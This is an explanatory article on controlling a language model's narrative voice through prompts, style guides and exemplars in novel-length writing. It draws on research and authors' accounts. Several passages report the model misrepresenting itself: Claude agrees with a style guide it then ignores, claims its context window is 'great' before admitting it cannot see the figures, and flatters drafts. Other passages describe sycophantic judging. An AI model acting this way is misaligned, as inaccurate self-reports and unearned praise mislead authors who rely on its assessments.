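# Steering a Language Model's Voice by Prompting in Long Creative Work

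## What it means to steer a model's voice by prompting

A large language model is a program that continues text. Authors who use one to draft novels and other long works can usually control it only through the text they give it, called a prompt. Steering a voice by prompting means using the prompt to make the model write in a chosen manner and keep writing that way throughout the work.

Voice here means the recurring choices of word, sentence, rhythm, distance and attitude that make prose sound like one narrator or author. Suppose a novelist wants the first-person narrator of a 100,000-word book to be flat and unsentimental, and never to explain what he feels. He might say, "They buried my brother on Thursday. I drove home and fed the dogs." If he added "because it was easier than admitting how much I missed him," the events would be the same, but he would sound like a different man because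 he explained his feelings.

Genre is less specific than voice. Her book could be a crime novel, but plenty of crime novels have chatty narrators, so a model that writes recognisable crime fiction on request may still be far from her voice. Plot consistency is also separate from voice. The brother who dies in chapter 2 has to stay dead in chapter 30, and a chapter can get every such fact right in the wrong voice. Voice does affect content a little, since a narrator who isn't allowed to explain his feelings can tell the reader less. Massaro (2026) argues more generally in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* that style and meaning can't be cleanly separated.

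### How a model continues a text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

This ability comes from pre-training, which produces a base model by training it to predict how books, news articles, code, forum threads and other documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To finish the story plausibly, a base model needs some representation of what both characters want and of the story's implicit author. Prompting can affect voice because the model represents that author. If the first three pages of a story are flat and unsentimental, the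 fourth will most likely be too.

The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once. For the novelist, it holds her instructions, any sample passages, her notes, the manuscript so far and the model's latest output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current Claude models. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page equates that to roughly 555,000 words. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel takes up about 180,000 tokens, so the window could hold five novels of that length.

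So the book fits in the context window, but the model may not use it well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot, though the warning concerns models' performance in general and does not mention prose style. A standard request to Claude Fable 5.1 also returns at most 128,000 tokens, or about 71,000 words, so she will usually have to generate the novel in instalments.

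Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that every turn of a conversation sends the whole context window to the model again. So when the novelist asks for chapter 12, the prompt includes the previous eleven chapters. If her brief is 600 words and the manuscript is 50,000, the brief makes up a little over one percent of what the model reads.

Chat applications also manage the context window for the user. When a conversation nears the limit, the Claude app has the model summarise it and replaces the original messages with the summary. A summary can record every event in a chapter without preserving any of the sentences that carried its voice. Writers who store their manuscript in one of the app's "projects" have a related problem. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, projects load only the content that seems relevant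 to the request, which may not include the sample passages.

### Post-training and the default voice

Most authors work with an assistant, which developers make by post-training a base model. They give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights, the numbers it learned in pre-training, so that the Assistant's replies better match what they prefer. Commonly, the model first learns to imitate example answers and then learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Post-training also shapes the model's default voice, the prose it writes when nobody specifies a style.

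Researchers can see how post-training changes a model's writing by comparing the model before and after. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two small open model families write very short stories at each stage of training, and measured how surprising each token was to a base model from the other family. Post-training made the stories 7 to 9 percent less surprising in one family and about 24 percent less in the other. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings, including fiction. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. These rates show that the post-trained prose is recognisable, but not that it is bad.

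Post-training does not strengthen every habit. In a small test, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays from the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The base version produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained version produced none.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured how far the output of sixteen models is from human prose, in a way that resembles the novelist's situation. They gave each model the first 500 words of human texts in contemporary British English and told the post-trained models to continue "in the same manner and style". Then they compared the output with what the human author had written next, using six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber had derived from 67 grammatical features.

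Most models differed from the human continuation in the same ways. Their prose was less personally involved and more informational, and it spelled out references that the human had left to the situation. They mostly succeeded in sounding like narrative. The largest Llama 3.1 base model came closest to the human text, with an average shift about as small as the difference between the two halves of a human text. When Milička and colleagues compared a chat-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with one not tuned for chat, the chat version's departures on the first two dimensions were mainly in fiction.

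The study's models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and counts of grammatical features cannot measure whether a narrator explains his feelings. Still, newer and larger models did not reliably do better, so age alone is no reason to dismiss the finding. Replacing a one-line system prompt with the long one used in ChatGPT changed GPT-3.5's style so much that it resembled OpenAI's newer models more than it resembled GPT-3.5 with the short prompt. This shows that a prompt can change a model's prose a lot, but not that the change will be the one the author asked for.

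Voice is also distinct from the assistant's own persona, the character that answers the novelist's messages. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity varied most along a dimension with roles close to the default Assistant, such as evaluator and consultant, at one end and roles such as ghost and bard at the other. In one model, the traits nearest the Assistant included patient, diplomatic and supportive, while sarcastic and flippant were at the far end.

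A supportive assistant can still write a cold narrator, just as a kind novelist can. But the narrator may pick up the assistant's manner and start being considerate about his brother. Moving the model away from the Assistant doesn't solve this by itself. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far in that direction by editing their internal activity, the models often became mystical and theatrical rather than flat.

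### What counts as prompting

Steering by prompting alone means changing only the text given to the model, not its weights, internal activations or sampling. Prompting takes several forms, which authors tend to combine.

- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads ahead of the conversation. Anthropic advises users to set a role there, to focus behaviour and tone.
- A style guide is a set of written rules for the prose, which the author supplies before drafting starts. The novelist's might ask for short declarative sentences. It will probably also contain negative constraints, which are instructions not to use some word, mark or device, such as "never name an emotion".
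- An exemplar is a passage in the wanted voice for the model to imitate. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer tone, and recommends varying them so that the model does not pick up patterns nobody intended. Three exemplars that all take place at funerals could produce a narrator who is forever at a funeral.
- Feedback on drafts tells the model what went wrong in the last attempt: "he's explaining himself again in the final paragraph".
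- Repeated reminders restate the rules every chapter or every few pages, on the theory that recent text counts for more.

Steering by prompting does not include three other methods. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen texts, such as one author's books. Altered sampling changes how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, usually through a randomness setting called temperature. Editing activations changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

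Most novelists cannot use the last of these, and even sampling settings are becoming harder to change. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, says on its *Claude Fable 5* page that users must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset. This may matter little, since Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style.

### Four questions about control

Suppose the novelist has written her style guide, pasted in two examples and received a chapter. Whether she controls the voice depends on the answers to four questions.

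1. Does the prompt move the prose toward the target?
2. Does the effect last?
3. Does it leave other qualities alone?
4. Can the author tell whether it worked?

A prompt can move a text toward the target and still damage it elsewhere. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects by treating a text as a point in a space whose axes measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. If z₀ is the original text, z\* the text the user asked for, and ẑ the text the model produced, the steering error is the distance between ẑ and z\*. The part of that error along the line from z₀ to z\* means the model changed the right thing too much or too little. The part at right angles to the line consists of side effects, which are changes nobody requested.

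Side effects were hard to reduce. In rewriting tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, the median side-effect score was 0.718, on a scale where 0 means that all the change followed the request and 1 means that none did. More detailed prompts helped a smaller model get the amount of change right, but its side effects stayed severe. When asked to make text harder to read, the models also made it more formal, and they did worse on requests that went against such pairings, such as making text harder to read but less formal.

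The novelist's request may well be of this awkward kind. She wants a close viewpoint without emotional intimacy, and a prompt that removes the sentiment could also remove the humour and the physical detail. The distinction can be applied to novels, but the numbers should not be, because Chang and colleagues tested single rewrites by models that are now more than a year old and left style to later work.

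Resistance to instructions is a model's failure to follow a rule that is plainly in its context window, and it affects whether the prompt changes the prose at all. Drift is a gradual movement away from the requested voice or role as the text or conversation grows, and it affects whether the change lasts. Reversion is drift back toward the model's default voice. For example, a reserved narrator may have begun to share his feelings by chapter 20. Carry-over is drift toward the style of the text already in the window, as when chapter 20 copies the tics of chapter 19. Carry-over could help the writer if the early chapters are good, because they then act as a very long example.

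Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user, here mainly praise or agreement that the writing doesn't deserve. It can make it harder for the author to tell whether the voice has stayed consistent. If the novelist asks the model whether chapter 12 still sounds like her narrator, a yes may be weak evidence that it does.

There are reasons besides flattery to distrust the answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini also had their models judge pairs of stories, and found that post-training made them more easily swayed by a story's length and by the order in which the two stories appeared. When asked which of two texts was more creative, one judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. These were small models, and all of them passed the same check when asked which text was better, so the wording of the question matters a good deal.

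The novelist's ability to judge drafts also limits what she can gain from the simplest remedy, asking for several and keeping the best. In the rewriting experiments by Chang and colleagues, taking the best of four attempts from a small model gave a lower steering error than any rewording of the prompt, but a formula chose the best attempt. The novelist has no such formula for her narrator, so she has to rely on her own reading, other people's, or a model's.

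## Authors' own accounts of writing long works with a model

Several authors have written long works with a language model and then described how they did it. Their accounts are useful because they include what the author asked for, what the model produced, and what the author did when it wasn't good enough. They also cover lengths that would be expensive to study in an experiment, from a 25,000-word novella to a space opera that is supposed to reach a million words.

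These accounts are less useful for working out why something succeeded. None of these authors wrote the same book both with and without a style guide. If a chapter improved after a change of prompt, the cause could have been the prompt, a newer model, or an author who had become better at planning chapters. The authors also mostly judged their own results, and someone who has spent months building software for the job will probably want it to have worked. Failures are probably underreported too, because someone who gives up after one bad chapter is unlikely to publish an essay about her method.

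### Marche's *Death of an Author*

Marche (2023), in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*, describes producing a murder mystery, *Death of an Author*, for Pushkin Industries. The commission was for about 25,000 words, 95 percent of them computer-generated. His tools are now several generations old, but he had a problem with voice that later authors also had.

Marche, a Canadian novelist and journalist, worked out the plot himself. He had ChatGPT write blocks of text and pasted them into Sudowrite, a writing application that used OpenAI's GPT models to expand, shorten or rephrase selected text. He told Sudowrite to make almost every passage more active or more conversational.

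Marche first tried the voice of Jim Thompson, an American crime novelist, and it failed. Marche blames himself, because he couldn't describe Thompson's layered irony in words that a model could use. Raymond Chandler seemed easier to describe, but when Marche simply asked for Chandler, he got what he calls a "tepid, banal rip-off", with a narrator musing about a "city of lost souls". He got better results by asking ChatGPT for a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry, then having Sudowrite make it active and conversational and convert it to the style of Ernest Hemingway.

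His explanation is that Chandler wasn't trying to write like Chandler. A duller explanation is that a model asked for Chandler by name could easily be imitating parodies of him, which must be common in the text that models learn from.

In an interview with the novelist and podcaster Joanna Penn (2023), he described how he wrote his prompts. He would ask for a paragraph that mixed simple and compound-complex sentences of varying length, add five or six adjectives for the style, and then list the information to include. For similes he used a third tool, from the Canadian company Cohere. He asked it for a simile about the smell of coffee, supplied other descriptions of that smell, and regenerated the output until he liked one. He told Penn that about fifteen great examples would produce good images without the same level of control. He credits Cohere with all the good lines in the book.

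That is early support for exemplars, but he also used a different model and picked the best of many attempts, and either could explain the better lines. A simile is also only one sentence, so a good one is weak evidence that a narrator will sound like himself for a whole chapter.

*WIRED*'s reviewer, in *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, found the prose compulsively readable but closer to Dan Brown than to Chandler. If so, Marche got the genre right but missed the voice he was aiming for.

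### Craft's planned million-word novel

*Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent* (Craft, 2026) describes a much larger project in three posts from March and April. Jason Craft builds software and did his doctoral work on very large story systems. He is writing a space opera with Claude through Claude Code, an Anthropic coding tool that lets the model read and edit files. Three months in, the manuscript and its supporting documents came to more than 626,000 words. Craft plans each chapter and sketches a lot of the dialogue, Claude writes the prose, and Craft edits it.

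For about the first week, Claude could read the whole manuscript before each session. Craft then wrote reference documents for Claude to load, and later built a searchable index that Claude can query while it works, for instance to get a summary of a character or find earlier scenes in a certain place. Even a one-million-token context window would be too small for 626,000 words, which is about 1.13 million tokens at the rate Anthropic gives for Claude Fable 5.1. So Claude drafts each chapter from a selection of the project's text, and that selection determines which examples of the book's voice it sees.

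He started with a list of stylistic conventions based on Edmund White, Elena Ferrante, Jon Fosse and Stan Lee. Claude's drafts had habits of their own all the same. Craft complains of constructions with "not", such as "Not a request", which he says can reach twenty per thousand words, or one every fifty words. Em dashes reached a similar density in some drafts. Claude also gave each dramatic moment its own one-sentence paragraph. He considers these superficial, and worries more about faults that are specific to fiction:

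- Characters talk like therapists. They diagnose their own emotions and tell each other "You're safe."
- The narrator explains what the scene means, which leaves the reader nothing to infer.
- Memories and feelings arrive as summaries, without the room, smell or gesture that would make them concrete.
- Scenes run two or three paragraphs past their natural end, while the narrator goes over what everybody learned.
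- Words such as "seemed" and "almost" soften events that the book should state as plain fact.

The novelist with the unsentimental narrator would run into most of these at once. For example, a narrator who buries his brother and then goes home to feed the dogs would not tell anyone they're safe.

### The style guide and the four prompts

Craft first tried writing a better style guide. He spent days on it with Claude, which replied enthusiastically, and the guide became longer and more precise, but the prose did not improve. Claude would read the guide, agree with every point and then write therapy-speak in the next scene. Claude ignored the guide from the start, so this is resistance to instructions rather than drift.

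He attributes the failure to a limit on what a model can do while generating. In his view, a model can follow a constructive instruction as it writes, such as one to give a character short sentences. It has more trouble with "don't write therapy-speak", because it must produce text and watch for forbidden patterns at the same time. So he split the work into four prompts:

1. Before drafting, Claude loads the character sheets and other context, and plans the scene.
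2. While drafting, it follows positive rules about structure, paragraph rhythm and dialogue.
3. It then checks the draft's vocabulary and descriptions against the reference material for each character.
4. Finally, it revises under the negative constraints. It strips out therapy-speak, merges the one-sentence paragraphs, cuts the hedging and removes the coda.

Prose reaches Craft only after the fourth step. The author had spent weeks trying to enforce every rule at once, and says he noticed the difference immediately.

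He also sorted the rules by how widely they apply. Seventeen principles, which he calls the Constitution, hold in every session. They require, for example, that a character's inner life rest on concrete sensory detail. Other rules belong to "registers", his term for complete style configurations for a stretch of the book. Each register has its own drafting rules, revision rules, exemplars and log of past corrections. One register marks dialogue with dashes instead of quotation marks. Another uses long sentences that follow a sensation through subordinate clauses. He can switch registers without changing the seventeen principles.

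Craft wanted different registers because he finds that any single machine-written style gets boring by 500,000 words. His project is therefore a better test of setting a voice than of holding one, and we can't learn from it whether Claude would keep the same style steady for a million words.

### Exemplars, learned rules and text checks

Rules alone produced what Craft calls "compliance without character". Claude could follow every rule and still write generic prose. It also tended to respond to corrections by deleting text, which damaged paragraphs that needed revising. The resulting loss of good material is a side effect in Chang and colleagues' sense.

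He responded by building a library of example passages for each register, taken from parts of the project that he thought had worked. Before Claude drafts a scene, a program finds the passages in the library that are closest in meaning to the scene plan. Claude receives these along with some passages that show the register going wrong.

Matching by meaning risks repetition because it finds scenes on the same subject. If the novelist used this system for a second funeral, it would probably give the model her first one, and she might get the same hymn and rain. The samples also come from prose that Claude drafted under Craft's direction, so they steer Claude toward the best it has already done, which may fall short of the voice Craft originally had in mind. The library was new when he described it, and he says only that he hopes the combination of rules and exemplars will work better.

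The system also collects rules from Craft's hand edits. After he edits a draft, Claude compares his version with its own, groups similar changes and records the patterns in the register's log, with a confidence level for each. Claude applies high-confidence patterns automatically in later revisions. When Craft has corrected something every time it appeared, Claude proposes the correction as a permanent rule. One candidate would be removing the "Not a..." construction, which Claude sometimes defends as dramatically necessary when Craft tells it to take one out.

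Craft says that first drafts have become measurably better because the drafting step has "internalized" these patterns, but his edits change the text that Claude reads at the start of the next session, not the model's weights. Mark Marino had a similar experience with a book he wrote with ChatGPT in the persona of "Chatty G". Marino and Wittig (2026) record in *Hallucinate This!* that when he opened a new conversation for a joint interview, he had to upload the book and supply fresh cues because ChatGPT had no access to the earlier transcripts.

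In the last step, Claude searches the text for known bad patterns, such as stock therapeutic phrases, and reports the count and line numbers of each. It fixes the obvious cases and leaves the doubtful ones to Craft. He thinks text searches can catch many or most of the faults on his list, which seems optimistic for the worst of them. A search will find "You're safe", but it won't find "because it was easier than admitting how much I missed him", which nobody has put on a list. Craft does not treat a clean result as proof of a good chapter, and compares the checks to the reports programmers use to see how much of their code they have tested.

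### When planning notes end up in the prose

Craft also found that material from his notes ended up in the book. He had based the cast on the Sefirot, the divine attributes of Kabbalah, to give Claude a ready set of character types. Claude put the scheme itself into the book, and characters turned out to be "completely Binah". They also knew names they hadn't learned yet and thought about events five chapters ahead. When Craft sketched dialogue in a chapter plan, Claude copied it word for word, so the characters spoke to each other in thesis statements.

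He now tags such sketches as intentions so that Claude uses its own words. He also keeps notes that should only inform the writing, such as those on a character's psychology, separate from facts that may appear on the page. He reports that this helped significantly.

This leak from notes into prose is a form of carry-over, and it matters a lot when the narrator is reticent. If the novelist's plan for chapter 12 explains that the narrator is devastated and can't admit it, she has put the sentence she doesn't want him to say into the context window.

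### What made the drafts better?

Craft says the drafts were fine in December and good by March. He says both his process and the models improved over that time, so the change can't be credited to the process alone.

Another problem with his explanation of why the style guide failed is that his system doesn't really keep positive and negative rules apart. Before drafting, Claude reads the examples of bad prose and the seventeen principles, which include bans on therapy-speak and on a narrator who interprets the scene. So it still writes its first drafts with plenty of negative constraints in the context window.

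Revising may simply be an easier task than drafting. To obey "never name an emotion" while drafting, a model has to avoid every sentence that would break the rule while also telling the story. In revision, the sentence that breaks the rule is already there, and the model only has to find it. If so, a revision pass would help however he worded the drafting rules. To tell the two explanations apart, he would have to draft the same scenes with the negative rules moved from one stage to the other, which is closer to what experiments on single negative constraints do.

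Craft's theory about what a model can manage while generating may come partly from Claude. He discloses that Claude drafted the posts from a plan they had made together, and that he then edited them. He also gives good reason to be careful with Claude's accounts of itself. When he asked Claude what it needed in order to write better, he found the answers "enthusiastic and plausible and often wrong". When he asked how its context window was holding up, Claude told him it was great, and then admitted it had no access to the figures.

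Craft says that too much constraint makes the prose consistent and dead. With too little, he says, Claude reverts to therapy-speak and one-sentence paragraphs within a session, so reversion can appear without hundreds of thousands of words.

### How much of this is prompting alone?

Most of Craft's method is prompting. Craft doesn't fine-tune the model or edit its activations. The principles, registers, exemplars, plans and logs are all text that Claude reads. The index and the pattern searches are ordinary programs that steer Claude only by choosing or producing more text for it to read. A patient person could get the same effect by copying and pasting. The author also mentions experiments with temperature, which would fall outside prompting, but reports no results from them.

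When Craft cuts a phrase or replaces a word by hand, he changes the book without going through the model. A finished chapter therefore shows what he and Claude can do together, and only Claude's unedited drafts show what the prompts can do. He doesn't say how much of a draft survives his editing. The prompts would account for most of the book's voice if he kept 95 percent of the sentences, but not if he kept half.

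His edits also become prompts. Claude turns them into rules, and a passage he has edited can become an exemplar. So even a first draft of chapter 40 may get part of its voice from sentences he fixed in chapter 10. This still counts as prompting alone, but an author can only get such prompts by doing a good deal of writing.

### Other novels from 2026

Yuichiro Kuzuryu, who runs a company and manages development projects, trusts rules more than Craft does. His blog post *I Turned Generative AI Into My Writing Team* (Clay Tech, 2026) describes how he used Claude to produce a Japanese novel of more than 300,000 characters about an English football club in about 25 days. He found that Claude handled instructions badly unless he made them systematic and gave the reason for each. He kept them in a handoff document, along with settled facts, historical notes and each character's manner of speech,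 so that every new session began from the same premises. Whenever he caught an oversight, he added another check to his procedure. He still filed more than 500 revision requests, and partway through he gave up on small fixes and switched to a full rewrite.

His disagreement with Craft is smaller than it looks, because most of the rules that Clay Tech describes concern facts, such as how old a character would be in a given year, which football tactic the hero has revealed so far, and whether people in 1980s Britain would toast with beer mugs. Claude can look up or work out these facts, but to follow a rule against sentimentality it has to judge whether a sentence is too sentimental for its narrator.

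Reen (2026), in *From sticky notes to a full novel*, describes a less successful attempt. Pat Reen, a hobby writer, spent several months building a writing application, then used it to produce a novel, *The Originality Engine*, in a weekend. The application let him assign each scene to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or xAI's Grok, and had separate steps for drafting, editing and continuity. The novel was coherent, but Reen thought it lacked a distinctly human voice. It sold one copy, possibly to someone he knew, though this is poor evidence about the prose because most self-published novels sell badly.

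The way Reen's application assembled its prompts may be part of the reason. For each scene, the model received character profiles, the setting, notes on the scene's purpose and summaries of the neighbouring scenes, followed by any existing draft of the scene itself. It did not receive the neighbouring scenes' finished prose, and summaries don't preserve a voice. Reen also liked being able to switch models because Claude's register was more controlled and Grok's was looser. Switching is useful for a single scene, but it means the novel has two default voices to hide instead of one.

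Reen would keep the feature for locking passages. He could put double braces around sentences he liked, and the application told the model to reproduce them exactly while it rewrote everything else. He found this reliable, but asking the model to preserve good text was not. Part of the advantage is that the braces mark exactly which text to copy, so the model doesn't have to infer which parts he considers good. Locking preserves the voice of existing text, but it helps with the voice of the next scene only if the locked sentences also serve as examples.

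Some of the explanations in these accounts are already out of date. According to *Press Workshop* (2026), which describes two novels that a team of seven AI agents produced for sale on Amazon, voice drifts and continuity fails at 80,000 words because a model can't hold 300 pages in context at once. But 80,000 words is about 144,000 tokens, a seventh of the context window of Anthropic's current models, so lack of room doesn't explain why their voice would drift at that length. The model may instead be making poor use of the text in its context, or reverting to its default voice.

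### Using the model only as an editor

Other authors write the sentences themselves and ask the model for criticism. *Writing With Robots* (Against Moloch, 2026) explains how to do this with Claude Opus 4.6. Its pseudonymous author writes essays about AI, so the account is more relevant to writing a style guide than to writing a novel. Claude first interviewed the author at length, read earlier essays and wrote a detailed guide to the ideal version of the author's style. The author later began to rewrite the guide from scratch and still asks Claude whether each section gives it enough information to make good editing decisions.

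The guide forbids Claude from editing a piece directly or suggesting more than one sentence at a time, because Against Moloch tends to copy Claude's phrasing without noticing. The danger here is that the human's voice will drift toward the model's.

Much of the guide consists of pairs of things to write and things to avoid. It tells Claude which concepts readers already know and which need explaining, and shows a wordy sentence next to a tighter one. Against Moloch finds that Claude does much better with concrete cases like these. Because the pairs are partly rules and partly samples, it is hard to tell which of the two accounts for the improvement.

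Even so, Claude takes some instructions too far. The author hedges too much, and Claude is good at catching this, but it sometimes pushes for claims that are too definite. When told to offer insight, Claude looked for profundity in routine news items.

A long style guide worked for Against Moloch but failed for Craft. The comparison is loose because the people, texts and models differ, but so does the task. Craft asked Claude to follow his guide while writing, whereas Against Moloch asks Claude to compare a finished draft with the guide and point out where the draft departs from it. This fits the idea that models are better at finding a fault than at avoiding it, which would also explain why Craft's revision step helped.

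Against Moloch and Craft also differ on whether to believe what Claude says it needs. Against Moloch kept a checklist that repeats material from elsewhere in the guide because Claude insisted that it stay. Craft asked Claude similar questions and often found the answers wrong. Against Moloch could test this by removing the checklist for a few essays and seeing whether the feedback got worse.

The guide also tells Claude not to offer insincere praise, because an editor is only useful if it is willing to criticise. Against Moloch credits this instruction with keeping sycophancy in check, and prints Claude's comments on a first draft. Claude first calls the piece strong, then calls the opening its weakest part, quotes a garbled sentence and concludes that the draft only just passes the guide's test for insight. These comments are more than flattery, but they don't show how much the instruction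 contributed. That would require comments on the same draft from a Claude that hadn't read the instruction.

The novelist Kevin Heath (2026) uses a much simpler prompt in *Improving writing style with AI*. He asks ChatGPT for "constructive feedback on this book", in the same words each time and in one long conversation that covers his whole crime series. The feedback on the first book praised the atmosphere and dialogue but identified repetition as his biggest issue. It listed phrases that recurred on almost every page and suggested cutting 20 to 30 percent of them. An author can check feedback like this by searching the manuscript for the listed phrases.

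Heath also uses the conversation to track his progress and sees clear improvement from book one to book two, but his method provides weak evidence of it. The context window contains ChatGPT's earlier criticism and shows which book came later, so the conversation itself could lead ChatGPT to report progress. He could put unlabelled chapters from both books into new conversations and see whether the later ones are still rated higher. The novelist could do the same with chapters 2 and 20 to find out whether her narrator has changed.

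### Samples, rules and rewriting

The authors who say most about voice tend to prefer samples to rules, with good reason. "Unsentimental" describes thousands of possible narrators, but a page in which the narrator describes his brother's funeral excludes nearly all of them. The page also shows habits the novelist might never think to put in a rule, such as how often the narrator uses people's names or whether he finishes his sentences.

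These accounts give only modest support for favoring samples over rules. Marche used samples but also changed models and selected heavily from the output, Craft's library was too new to judge, and Against Moloch aimed for good criticism rather than good prose. None of them wrote the same scene with rules only and then with samples only. Rules are also useful when the author can say exactly what would break them, as with a character's age or a banned phrase. For the rest of the voice, it makes sense for a novelist to supply both and take more care choosing the samples.

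The writers agree much more strongly that prompting alone isn't enough. Craft edits every draft by hand. Reen would use the same application again but do more of the writing himself. Despite his rules, Kuzuryu changed his mind about how much work he was saving once he began revising. In Clay Tech's *AI Cuts Only a Little Work From Japanese Editing* (2026), he lists odd phrasing, dropped particles, needless section breaks and paragraphs split into fragments. He changed one sentence, in translation, from "Stephen, outside the circle of players, holding his notebook, stood there" to "Stephen stood outside the circle of players, holding his notebook."

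These faults were small, and he had to find them line by line. He concluded that the model had saved him the work of writing from scratch but hardly any of the work of making the book good, and he wondered whether the process was only slightly easier than writing it himself. This is a serious problem for a long work. A novelist can write a rule once and use it for ten chapters or forty, but if she has to read every line to check that her narrator hasn't started explaining himself, checking forty chapters will take four times as long as checking ten.

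## Studies of writers at work with language models

The writers in the last section chose to write about themselves, and most had a finished book or a working method to show for it. Researchers have also interviewed and watched groups of writers, so at least someone else picked the questions and reported the answers. These studies contain a lot about how much control writers feel they have, but they are less informative about whether a prompt produced the voice the writer wanted, because a writer can feel in control for two different reasons.

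### Control over the text and control over the process

A writer controls the text if her prompt determines how the output reads, and she controls the process if she decides when to use the model and what to keep, cut or rewrite. Suppose the novelist asks for the paragraph in which her narrator comes home from his brother's funeral. She throws away nine versions because they explain his grief, then rewrites most of the tenth. She could reasonably say she was in control, since she chose every word that went into the book, but her prompt steered the model badly all ten times.

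Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, ran something close to a placebo test of control over the text. Nine professional and nine non-professional writers each spent 15 minutes with one of three writing tools. All three tools used GPT-3.5 to add about 100 words to the end of the story, and they differed mainly in appearance. One had a chat window and another had a sparkling quill to click. The third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, but these controls were not connected to anything.

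Some of the six people who got the sliders felt that the sliders gave them more control. One, an AI consultant, said that being able to adjust the parameters made users more confident. Another turned down the verbosity and creativity halfway through and noticed that this "didn't really seem to do much of anything". So a control can make writers feel that they are steering the text even when it has no effect. Adding another rule to an already long style guide may give a novelist the same feeling.

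In these tools, writers could change the voice only through the story itself, which the model read before continuing. Only five of the eighteen writers mentioned steering this way. One of them, a novelist and playwright, kept trying to get a different tone and felt that it took a lot of prompts. Other writers felt in control because they could edit. One said she was obviously in control because she had deleted the sentences she didn't like, which is control over the process.

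The professionals also tended to feel that a text was theirs if the language was theirs, while the non-professionals cared more about whose ideas it contained. If that holds generally, amateurs' satisfaction with a tool is poor evidence that it can handle voice. But each group had only nine people, and Carrera and colleagues found so few other differences that they analysed the groups together.

### Writers who already use AI

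*From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 creative writers who already used AI regularly, most of them for about a year or more. They included novelists, poets, essayists and songwriters. Between November 2023 and July 2024, the lead researcher interviewed each writer for 90 minutes and spent about half an hour of that time watching them work on their own projects with their usual software.

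Writers who wanted to keep their own voice either rewrote the model's text heavily or gave it long samples of their prose to match. Guo and colleagues found that the writers exercised much of their control when evaluating the output. They checked it against their voice, the story's logic and the genre's conventions, then changed the prompt and tried again if it fell short. One romance novelist judged each sentence by whether they could have written it themselves. This takes skill, but it is control over the process. Guo and colleagues do not report how many attempts a usable passage took, so it is unclear whether the samples worked well or the writers were just good at rejecting unsuitable output.

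Writers with a clear idea of what they wanted often preferred to write the passage themselves. They were more likely to use the model when they were unsure, and therefore easier to satisfy. A songwriter who hasn't decided how a verse should sound can accept almost any verse. One participant reported having very low expectations and usually being able to work with whatever the model produced. A poet valued the model's mistakes because they suggested new ideas. A novelist whose narrator already has a distinct voice can't accept such a wide range of output.

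Fewer than 18 people in this study were steering a voice by prompting alone. Six used AI mainly for supporting tasks, such as research and feedback. One of the others had fine-tuned models on their own writing. Another used older base models that offered several continuations, so some of the credit for the results should go to the writer's choices among them.

### Why felt ownership is a poor measure of voice

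One of Guo's participants, a fantasy novelist, wrote with NovelAI, a service that continues a manuscript from wherever the cursor is. The novelist credited the AI with 30 to 35 percent of the work and felt the book was less their own, partly because the AI was "so good at mimicking the style and extending it".

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *TombWriter*, found the opposite combination. They gave five experienced writers the TombWriter tool for three days to develop stories they cared about. The writers defined characters and scenes, then built each scene from beats, which are short descriptions of single dramatic actions. The model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turned the beats into prose in a chosen style and genre only at the end.

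All five writers said that the story was theirs, but several said it didn't sound like them. One felt that voice and style were "lost almost entirely" but still claimed the story because the premise and characters were the writer's own. Another felt in control "up until the last step", when the prose appeared.

If writers can feel less ownership of a text when the imitation is good, and still feel ownership when their voice is gone, then asking them whether a text feels like theirs won't tell us much about its voice. The loss of voice in TombWriter isn't very surprising, because the model wrote from abstract descriptions, much as the model in Reen's application wrote from summaries. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that future tools could add example passages.

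### What playwrights ran into

The longest of these studies followed professional playwrights for seven months as they tried to write a theatre script with commercial models. In the seven interviews, the playwrights generally called the models unsuitable for playwriting, although they enjoyed the experience and found the models somewhat useful for brainstorming and editorial work. According to Andersson and Elmqvist's summary, the playwrights insisted that the creative effort was their own, and most ended up rejecting the technology.

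In *Roleplay with Large Language Model-Based Characters*, Grigis and De Angeli look back on this study, which they conducted. They name political correctness, avoidance of taboo subjects and general clumsiness as the main obstacles. The playwrights found that the models would not engage in conflict, which a play can hardly do without. Through trial and error, many of them began telling the model to be a character and then talking to it. These conversations gave them inspiration, so the model was useful without having to write in the right voice. Grigis and De Angeli also warn that participants' digital skills may have affected the results, so some of the failures could be due to the prompting.

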